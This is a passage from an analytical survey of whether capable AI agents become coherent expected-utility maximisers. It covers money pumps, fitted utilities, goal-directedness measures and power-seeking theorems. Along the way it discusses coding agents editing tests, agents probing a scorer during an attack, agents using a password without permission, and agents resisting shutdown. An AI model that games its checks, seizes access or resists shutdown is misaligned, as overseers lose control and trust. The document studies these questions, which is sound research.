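Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose the coding agent has no preference between a fast program and a readable one. If it is indifferent, making the fast program slightly faster would lead it to prefer that program. If it cannot compare speed with readability, it may still have no preference after the improvement.

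The two programs are Fast and Readable, and Slower is a slightly slower version of Fast. The agent prefers Fast to Slower but cannot compare Readable with either. Its preferences therefore permit it to swap Fast for Readable and then Readable for Slower, which leaves it with a worse version of the program it started with.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid this loss without completing its preferences, by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Fast, it refuses Slower and keeps Readable. Thornley is also interested in using incomplete preferences to design agents that do not resist being shut down.

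Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness on the assumption that what an agent should choose depends only on what it can still get. An agent holding Readable should then treat Slower the same way whether or not it ever had Fast, which rules out Thornley's policy. The assumption may be a sound principle of rationality, but an AI system that records its past options can easily violate it.

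Thornley's policy does need that record. A coding agent that starts each session with no memory of the last could swap Fast for Readable on Monday and Readable for Slower on Tuesday. Two copies taking turns on the project could do the same. A complete ranking would prevent this without any memory, so developers might find it the easier solution.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he is asking how AI will behave, whereas Thornley asks whether it will actually decide by maximising expected utility. He does not develop the point. He does define preferences as dispositions to choose, but even if an agent always chooses something, its choices need not fit a complete ranking. Suppose the agent starts with Readable and swaps it for Slower. A trader then offers it either Fast or Readable in exchange, and it takes Readable. It has obeyed Thornley's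 policy and is back where it began. But it has chosen Slower over Readable and Readable over Fast, while preferring Fast to Slower, and no ranking of the three programs fits all of that. The threat of exploitation therefore supports completeness only for agents that don't keep track of what they have turned down.

### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

Even if violating an axiom exposes an agent to a sure loss, capable systems will avoid the loss only if doing so is worth the effort. Developers work hard to make AI competent, customers choose competent products, and AI systems help to train their successors. Bales accepts that these pressures will tend to remove exploitable preferences, but doubts that they will remove every one.

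He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote even though firms face fierce competition, and majority voting can produce the same circular preferences as it did for the three reviewing services that voted on patches. A democracy's preferences can also cycle as one government replaces another. Either exploitation harms these institutions little, or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. The comparison with AI is loose, because voters and directors value having a say, while a developer has no similar reason to leave a cycle in a coding agent's preferences.

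How much an agent benefits from having unexploitable preferences depends on who might exploit them. A real exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods in question. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still be taken advantage of in other ways. A fraudster can give it false information, an investor can profit from knowing more about the stock market than it does, and a state can threaten it with force.

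However, AI systems may be easier to exploit than people. Bales notes that an adversary might obtain an AI's source code. Anyone can also ask a public language model thousands of questions and search the answers for cyclic preferences. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) have already constructed money pumps against language models, and combinations of bets on which a model is certain to lose.

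An agent can also waste resources when no one is exploiting it, as Yudkowsky's hospital administrator did. A coding agent with circular preferences among three designs might rewrite a program over and over. Its developer would notice this and train the agent out of it, but nothing would prompt her to correct circular preferences among options that never come up.

Bales describes three drawbacks of removing such cycles. One is that the work could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Another is the amount of computation required. If the state of a project depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, it has about a trillion possible states, and an agent that maximised expected utility exactly would have to take all of them into account. An agent that merely behaved as if it did so would have to solve the same problem in some other way. Bales does not consider this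 decisive, because an agent can group states together or approximate the answer.

An AI with cyclic preferences can have a reason not to repair them, provided it cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about. This counts against Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will repair their own preferences. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying for a worse outcome.

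Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One explanation is that more intelligent agents distinguish more options, which gives them many more chances to contradict themselves. An agent has 45 pairs to compare among ten options and 499,500 among a thousand.

Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation is probably not worth what it would take to achieve. He still holds the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. Katja Grace argued for a similar pressure in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021). This view is close to Yudkowsky's own claim, which covers only incoherence that people could detect. Experiments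 are needed to find out how strong the pressure is and how close it brings real systems to maximising expected utility.

### Utilities fitted to language models

The best-known evidence that language models grow more consistent comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked more than 20 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They usually asked each question ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the comparisons likely to be most informative.

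The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated it as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

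The fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons more accurately for more capable models, which also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

Low rates of cycling are weak evidence by themselves, since a program that ranked the outcomes alphabetically would have no cycles. But Mazeika and colleagues also ran tests that an alphabetical ranking would probably fail. They asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that larger models gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. They also described 20 situations in which one state makes a later one more likely, such as hard work leading to promotion. Larger models' utilities better fitted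 the pattern of valuing the first state as a means to the second. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

The final test used open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore help predict choices outside the A-or-B format, although a strict maximiser would have named that option every time.

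The models differed in training as well as size, so these trends do not isolate the effect of capability. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that training data influence the utilities, because larger models also have more similar utilities.

### Are the preferences stable?

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model as indifferent when its answer depends on the order of the options, which makes the models look more consistent. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and always chose the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o says "A" when it is roughly indifferent, so they average over the two orders and record a 50–50 preference. This reading is plausible, and it improved the predictions for many models, but counting the two answers as a contradiction would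 give more inconsistency from the same data.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes affected the results. They translated the questions into other languages, added typos, reworded them, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical about related methods. They tested three assumptions behind surveys of language models' cultural values: that a model's answers reflect a stable property of the model rather than the survey's design, that its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that prompts can reliably make it represent a particular culture. They found significant limitations and called for systematic checks. Cultural surveys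 differ from tests of utility theory, but both infer what a model values from its answers to artificial questions.

Andrews reports that Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested models' preferences, so the strength of the earlier finding is in dispute. Andrews also reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but considerably fewer when models used more reasoning. This reduction gives some support to the idea that capability pushes models towards coherence, since thinking longer usually makes models more capable.

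### Tests taken from the axioms

We call a model coherent when a utility function fits its answers well enough, and how well is enough is partly a matter of judgement. Andrews proposes tests with an exact standard, based on theorems that give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite set of answers to fit a certain kind of rational agent. A model whose answers meet these conditions has passed every test of that kind of rationality that could be built from those answers.

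The simplest of his tests scores an agent's stated probabilities by the largest profit, per unit staked, that someone could guarantee by betting against them. The score is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent. The agent that gave heads 0.6 and tails 0.7 would score 0.15. A computer can calculate the score efficiently even when there are many related events.

Another test concerns spending. Suppose a coding agent has a budget of 10 to divide between test runs and code reviews:

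| Day | Price of a test run | Price of a review | Test runs bought | Reviews bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

On each day, the other day's purchases would have cost only 8. The agent's choice on day 1 therefore showed that it preferred the first combination, and its choice on day 2 showed that it preferred the second. If it always prefers more to less, no utility function explains both choices. We can measure the violation by how far we must shrink the budget in these comparisons before the contradiction disappears. Here we must shrink it by 20%, so the agent has an efficiency score of 0.8. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than people achieved in similar experiments. But Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gives a model little opportunity to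 make inconsistent choices.

A model could pass both tests and still fail to combine its probabilities and preferences properly. Andrews therefore describes a third test, in which a model buys claims that pay out in different states of the world. The test is whether one set of probabilities and one utility function, with the usual aversion to risk, can explain all the purchases. He found no study that had run this test on language models. In related work that he cites, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated probabilities do not fully explain their decisions.

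Consistency also depends on whose preferences the test measures. Andrews would give a model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and test it within that role, because different roles need not agree. But he still counts it as a violation if the model's answer changes when the same problem is reworded. He reports that Wen (2025) made models' spending less consistent by assigning them specialist roles, such as a biotechnology expert. This fits the persona account, in which a network can simulate many characters.

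Andrews also proposes using his scores as training penalties. If developers do this, models will become more coherent because of that training. This would push models towards maximising utility, but it would not show that capability alone produces coherence.

### Systematic and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that misaligned AI may fail by being "a hot mess" with no consistent goal. He argued that people who fear a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal assume it will be extremely coherent, even though humans are intelligent and often undermine themselves.

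To test the idea, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

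For example, suppose a coding agent passes a test with probability p. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the agent's bias² is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its total error is 1 − p. Its error-incoherence is therefore p. The table applies the measure to agents that each face ten tests.

| Agent's results | Average failure rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth | 10% | 0 |
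| Passes each test 90% of the time | 10% | 0.9 |
| Passes each test 20% of the time | 80% | 0.2 |

The first two agents fail equally often, but the first always fails in the same place. The third is much worse than the second but scores as more coherent, so an agent's error-incoherence can rise as it improves.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. Errors were more random on questions that required longer reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were more random in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

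The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an alternative explanation. Long arguments may be able to make more wrong answers look plausible than short ones can, in which case the pattern would reflect the questions rather than the models.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

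In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM replies that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. He adds that a superhuman system with a tiny error rate could still score as highly incoherent if its few errors were random. An unsigned reply from the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The current version of the "Hot Mess" paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

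Random errors also don't show that a system lacks a utility function. A coding agent might aim for working code on every attempt but guess a different cause of the fault each time. Nor do consistent errors show that a system has a utility function, since a heating thermostat wired to an air conditioner makes the same mistake every time. The study therefore doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who measured whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing them about.

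Developers can remove some of the randomness. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. A coding agent could try several repairs in separate copies of a project, but averaging its attempts cannot restore a database after it has deleted the only copy.

Averaging also doesn't correct errors caused by a badly chosen training objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that these errors will dominate as models grow more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may be an example, since almost all the agents METR analysed sought information about the scorer or access to it. But METR selected agents that had joined the attack, and these agents had been reading one another's messages, so they were not independent attempts.

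### From stated choices to long jobs

Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they would choose, for example between a kayak and $10, but the answers had no consequences. Hägele and colleagues studied agents that act, but they measured whether the agents' code passed tests, not whether a single set of preferences explained what the agents did over several hours. Both studies also used models that are now far behind the most capable ones.

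A better experiment would connect the two. Researchers could ask increasingly capable coding agents to rank outcomes such as a late repair, an unreadable program and an edited test suite. They could then give the agents long jobs that force trade-offs between these outcomes, and test whether utilities fitted to these rankings predict what the agents do. If the predictions improved with capability on jobs of fixed difficulty, that would favour Omohundro and Yudkowsky, particularly if developers had not trained the agents to be consistent. If the best agents kept circular or incomplete preferences and lost nothing by it, that would favour Bales and Thornley.

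Researchers could also train an agent on tasks where circular preferences about program designs slow it down, then test whether its preferences about unrelated matters become more consistent. If they do, that would suggest that pressure in one area can produce something close to a utility maximiser. If the agent becomes consistent only about program designs, that would support Bales's view that exploitation removes incoherence mainly where it is likely to harm the agent.

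## Does the utility model predict anything?

Suppose growing capability did push a coding agent into satisfying all four axioms. Its developer would then know that it behaves as if it maximises expected utility, but Bales thinks she could not predict from the theory alone whether it will edit the tests. He rejects the premise he calls informativeness, because a modeller can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

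### A utility function for every behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. We can assign any system a utility of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for anything else it might have done, and the system then maximises its utility by definition. This is true even of a creature that only twitches on the ground, an example from Grace (2021). Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't show that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense. A LessWrong post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts this as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

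The construction works because the theorem doesn't limit what may count as an outcome. "The code works" is an outcome of the coding job, but so is "the agent typed these 412 commands in this order". Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that coherence hardly restricts an agent whose preferences may concern whole histories. Bales adds that the modeller can choose the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Someone who carries an umbrella on a cloudless day may expect rain or may like carrying umbrellas.

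Even an apparent money pump can disappear. Suppose a shopper starts the week with an apple. She pays a cent to swap it for a banana on Monday, another to swap the banana for a carrot on Tuesday, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple on Wednesday. If utility depends only on what she holds and what she has paid, her choices require

u(banana) − c > u(apple), u(carrot) − c > u(banana), u(apple) − c > u(carrot)

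where c is the value of a cent to her. Adding the three together gives −3c > 0, which is impossible if she values money. But a modeller can date the outcomes, so that a banana on Monday and a banana on Tuesday have different utilities:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a cent is worth 0.01, the three trades bring her 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple brings her 1. No other plan brings more than the three trades. This description may be right, since she might like variety, in which case nobody has cheated her. But the modeller could have filled in a table like this for any sequence of trades, and could add a Thursday column with the 1 in any row, so the model fits everything she has done without predicting what she will do next.

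An experimenter can close part of this loophole when the agent is a computer program by restoring it to the same saved state on the same Monday before offering each pair. If it picks the banana over the apple, the carrot over the banana and the apple over the carrot, dating the outcomes no longer explains the choices. Only a utility function that also depends on what else was on offer would fit them. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models for separate comparisons of this sort, so they could have found a high rate of cycles, but the rate was low.

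### Restricting the utility functions

To get predictions, a modeller has to decide in advance which utility functions to consider. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. The modeller can let utility depend only on variables that exclude the system's own actions, or penalise complicated utility functions.

Suppose the developer has watched her coding agent edit the tests in three jobs. If she considers only two possible goals for the agent, "the tests pass" and "the code works", and she knows that its beliefs are accurate, she can rule out the second. If the agent has the first goal, it should edit the tests again in a similar job. That prediction could fail, so the model now has some empirical content.

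It is only as good as her list, though. Editing may also have been the fastest way to finish, and an agent whose utility function favors speed would stop editing in a project where a one-line repair takes less time. To leave speed off the list, she must already know something about how the agent's training treated slow work. A predictive utility model therefore requires some of the particular knowledge that a general model was supposed to make unnecessary.

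In a reply to Shah published by AI Impacts, Grace argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more probable than others. This is a fair point, but it depends on an assumption about what coherent agents are likely to value. If they were as likely to value an exact series of twitches as to value money or working code, learning that an agent is coherent would not make purposeful behaviour more likely.

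A comment on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* says that someone who fears capable AI must argue separately that the AI cares about outcomes, and that developers may be making this true by training AI on outcomes. The comment mentions reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Such training is a good reason to expect a coding agent to care about results of some kind, but that reason comes from how the agent was trained, not from the utility model. Training on one outcome may also instil a different goal, as the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun show.

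### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turn this approach into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

To calculate it, a researcher picks a utility function U and works out what an agent pursuing U would do. She should not assume that the agent is good at it. For every level of expected utility that an agent could reach, she therefore takes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, these policies give each action a a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), the formula that Ortega and colleagues derived for an agent with a uniform default policy. She then finds the β that best predicts the system's real choices and compares its predictions with chance:

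MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, she adds up the terms.

In one of their examples, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction of 50/50 would score log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score doesn't change if the researcher multiplies every utility by ten, because the best β becomes ten times smaller.

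Now suppose the coding agent edits the tests in 80% of jobs, repairs the code in 10% and asks the user in 10%. With the success rates used throughout, the calculation gives these results:

| Utility function | β | Repair | Edit | Ask | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 7.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Code works | −3.2 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The second line has a higher score, but its β is negative, so it describes an agent that tries to avoid working code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure rates a system that does as badly as possible by some standard as at least as goal-directed as one that does as well as possible. They suggest one could make such scores negative, which would turn 0.45 into −0.45. Even then, the record by itself is slightly more consistent with an agent that wants broken code than with one that wants passing tests. A job with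 read-only tests would distinguish the two, because only the agent that wants passing tests would have a reason to repair the code or ask.

If the researcher doesn't know which utility function to try, she can take the highest score over a class of them. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a neural network in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four, and scored the best policy in each case. As the goal got easier to reach, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The highest score over the class stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their moves well.

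Researchers exclude trivial utility functions by choosing which variables utility can depend on. If it could depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. If the researcher leaves out the variable that the system is actually optimizing, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore interpret a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. A score also applies only to the situations the system usually encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

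### Performance compared with ability

MEG depends on skill as well as on effort. A clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese can get the same score as an agile one that hardly cares. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

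GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (achievable performance − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if they are poor, and 0 if it acts at random. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Random choices give 16 cm on average. If a model can measure the blocks well enough to average 17.6 cm but averages only 16.8 cm, its score is (16.8 − 16) ÷ (17.6 − 16) = 0.5.

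The researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in Blocksworld, a simulated world with three to five blocks, and had four tasks:

- information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower;
- cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible;
- plan and execute: also build those towers, while random changes to their actions and stray passages from Wikipedia get in the way;
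- a combined task, which requires all of this without the heights given in advance.

The researchers tested each model on the separate steps, such as estimating one block's height or building a tower to a given design. They then estimated what the model could achieve by simulating it performing every step of the larger task as well as it had in those tests.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the information-gathering and combined tasks were within the margin of error. The clearest failure was in measuring block heights. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, and models could take as many as they liked. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall, one measurement of each puts them in the right order about 67% of the time, but averaging ten measurements of each raises this to about 91%. Every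 model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once and built a suboptimal tower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar on a persistence test in which a tower kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply losing track of long conversations. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the steps one at a time, in an equally long conversation, than when given the whole task, so length was not the full explanation.

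These results count against the simplest utility model of these systems, in which the utility function is the instructed goal. That goal includes no penalty for measuring, so a maximiser would have kept measuring for as long as its choice of blocks might change. Adding a penalty for each measurement could save the model. Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar, since developers may have trained AI systems to keep their output short and finish promptly. But unless someone measures that penalty separately, it is another free parameter that can be set to fit any number of measurements.

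The method assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also underuses its ability on the small tasks, the researchers will underestimate that ability and give the model too high a score. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. The results therefore describe ordinary chat models of early 2025, and today's coding agents may behave quite differently.

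### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections modify the example of the mouse looking for cheese. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every policy is equally good at finding it, and they object that a mouse wandering at random looks just like one searching for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes.

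These cases are weaker objections than they seem. MEG is 0 in both because no policy affects the result, and 0 is the right score for behaviour that provides no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score here, but a researcher need not interpret it as success. They suggest that the measure of Everitt and colleagues might handle such cases because it accounts for what a system can do, but that measure is undefined for the black hole, where achievable and random performance are equal and the ratio's denominator is therefore zero.

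Their objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The same behaviour fits all of these goals. Changing the situation can rule some of them out, but there is always a more detailed goal to consider. A developer can give her agent a second project to see whether it wants tests to pass in general or only in the current project, but she cannot run every such experiment, so she has to decide which distinctions matter for the predictions she needs.

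Another objection is that the standard method for single agents does not apply when two mice choose at once and each responds to the other, because the causal graph then contains a loop. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Leike and colleagues avoid the loop by fixing the other agents' policies, but this leaves out how those agents adapt.

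Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system. This resembles the claim that agency is frame-dependent. They would rather observe groups of agents in realistic simulations, but they acknowledge that people may later use AI agents in ways nobody thought to simulate. They are open to the reply that these measures are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted much of this by treating a score as evidence relative to chosen variables. A measure can depend on such choices and still predict well, as long as the researcher makes them before seeing the result.

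### Why very different goals might favour power

The utility model's best-known prediction comes from Omohundro, who argued that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. If most utility functions lead to the same behaviour, a modeller could predict it without knowing the agent's goal, and the triviality objection would matter much less.

Alex Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2021 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can let its operator shut it down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Take any reward function that gives the four states different values and makes shutdown the best. Swapping shutdown's value with that of any of the other three states makes staying on better. If every assignment of the values is equally likely, staying on is therefore best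 in three cases out of four. In general, optimal policies tend to favor states that keep more options open.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it concerns Markov decision processes with a finite set of states, in which the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards for the states it visits. The word "most" also refers to rearrangements of a reward function, not to the goals that developers actually give AI. Developers don't choose those goals at random when, for example, they train a coding agent to stop when told. In a critique that Tarsney cites, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems don't strongly support fears of catastrophe.

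According to Tarsney, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that many final goals share some instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them. He also warns that, under some definitions of power, the claim that power is a shared instrumental goal is true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any drawbacks, then of course it is useful to have. The triviality objection to utility also applies to power defined this way.

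### When the prediction is informative

Tarsney tries to state a version that is true without being empty. He defines power without mentioning the agent's own goals. An agent in some position can choose among strategies, each of which gives a lottery over final outcomes, and a more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. He then considers a random agent, which maximises expected utility but has a randomly generated utility function. The method of generating it must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any range of utility functions, and must almost never make the agent indifferent to everything. His results depend on what "wider" means:

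| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Takes it more often than not |
| The same, with room around each of those lotteries to shift probability in any direction | Takes it almost certainly |
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more, once someone relabels the outcomes | Takes it at least half the time |
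| The same after relabelling, with room in every direction | Takes it more often than not |

Survival roughly fits the first line, because a deleted agent gets a single lottery that it could also get, more or less, by staying on and doing nothing. Free information fits too, at least in its weaker form, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. But real choices rarely satisfy these conditions. For example, a coding agent that takes administrator rights on a server gains new options but may lose the developer's trust, and with it the option of working unwatched.

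Tarsney proves that no scale of power that ranks every pair of positions can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can exclude any one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of ⅓. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of ½, and the other three each have ⅙. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position but has only a ⅚ chance in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that likes only one outcome has a ⅓ chance of getting it in the first position and a ½ chance in the second, so it prefers the second. Which position random agents usually choose depends on whether most of them like many outcomes or only a few, so a modeller has to know something about their goals.

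The prediction becomes more informative for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because nearly every utility function ranks that position close to the top. Suppose getting caught means failure, which is worth 0 to the agent. If administrator rights would raise its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, it should try to take them only if the risk of getting caught is below about 11%. If nearly absolute power would raise its chance from 0.1 to 1, it should accept any risk below 90%. Tarsney therefore thinks the claim may be relatively uninformative about AI in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can dominate and trying to is dangerous.

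His argument assumes expected utility maximisation, and he doubts that avoiding sure losses is enough to establish it. He also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Developers might train an agent to dislike taking power, and the prediction would then fail for that agent. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In his example, each member of a group of very deferential friends has complete power over which pizza the group orders.

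### Whether rival models predict the same behaviour

Everitt and colleagues did not set out to test these claims, but their experiment is relevant to one of them. Tarsney's results cover several goals, including information. In Blocksworld, the chat models of 2025 took too few measurements, even though measurements were unlimited and carried no penalty. Ortega and colleagues' model can explain this if taking and combining measurements requires computation. The persona account can also explain it if the Assistant is a character who likes to finish promptly. The utility model does worse than both on this task unless the modeller adds a hidden penalty for measuring.

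The agents' interest in their scorer during the Hugging Face attack seems to support the utility model, since a utility maximiser whose utility rose with its score might do the same. But training could have strengthened the habit of looking for a scorer, and a network playing the part of a hacker might behave like this even if a high score were not its goal. Active inference would predict some of the same behaviour from curiosity alone. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss earlier studies by Greenblatt and others (2024) and Meinke and others (2025), in which language models' written reasoning revealed goals that departed from their instructions. They warn that such evidence depends on human judgement and on how likely the test situation is to arise in real use.

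A developer could design a test for which the models make different predictions. Suppose her coding agent finds a password that it has no permission to use. In some jobs, the password opens a log that would help the agent fix the code. In others, it opens files that the agent has never seen but that are unrelated to the job. In the rest, it opens a copy of files that the agent already has. If the agent knows which case it is in and wants only working code, the utility model predicts that it will use the password only in the first case, and only if the risk is low enough. An active inference agent might also use it in the second case, to gain information. If the agent uses it in all three, habit or character explains its behaviour better than a desire for working code does.

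## Do capable systems contain the parts the models assume?

To turn an as-if model of a coding agent into a mechanism model, a researcher has to show that the agent contains parts that perform the functions the model assigns them. Dovetail lists three such parts: a representation of values, a world-model and a planning process. In the coding agent, the first would mark passing tests or working code as desirable, the second would predict what an edit will do, and the third would compare possible edits before the agent makes one.

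Some researchers try to prove that any system with certain abilities must have learned certain facts about its environment. Others examine trained networks directly.

### Inferring beliefs from a change of treatment

Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. Which treatment works better depends on a hidden state of the patient. Suppose these are the cure rates:

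| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An experimenter puts the patient in state A with probability p and tells the agent p. Treatment 1 cures the patient with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), and treatment 2 with probability 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p). These probabilities are equal at p = 0.5, so an optimal agent gives treatment 2 when p is below 0.5 and treatment 1 when it is above.

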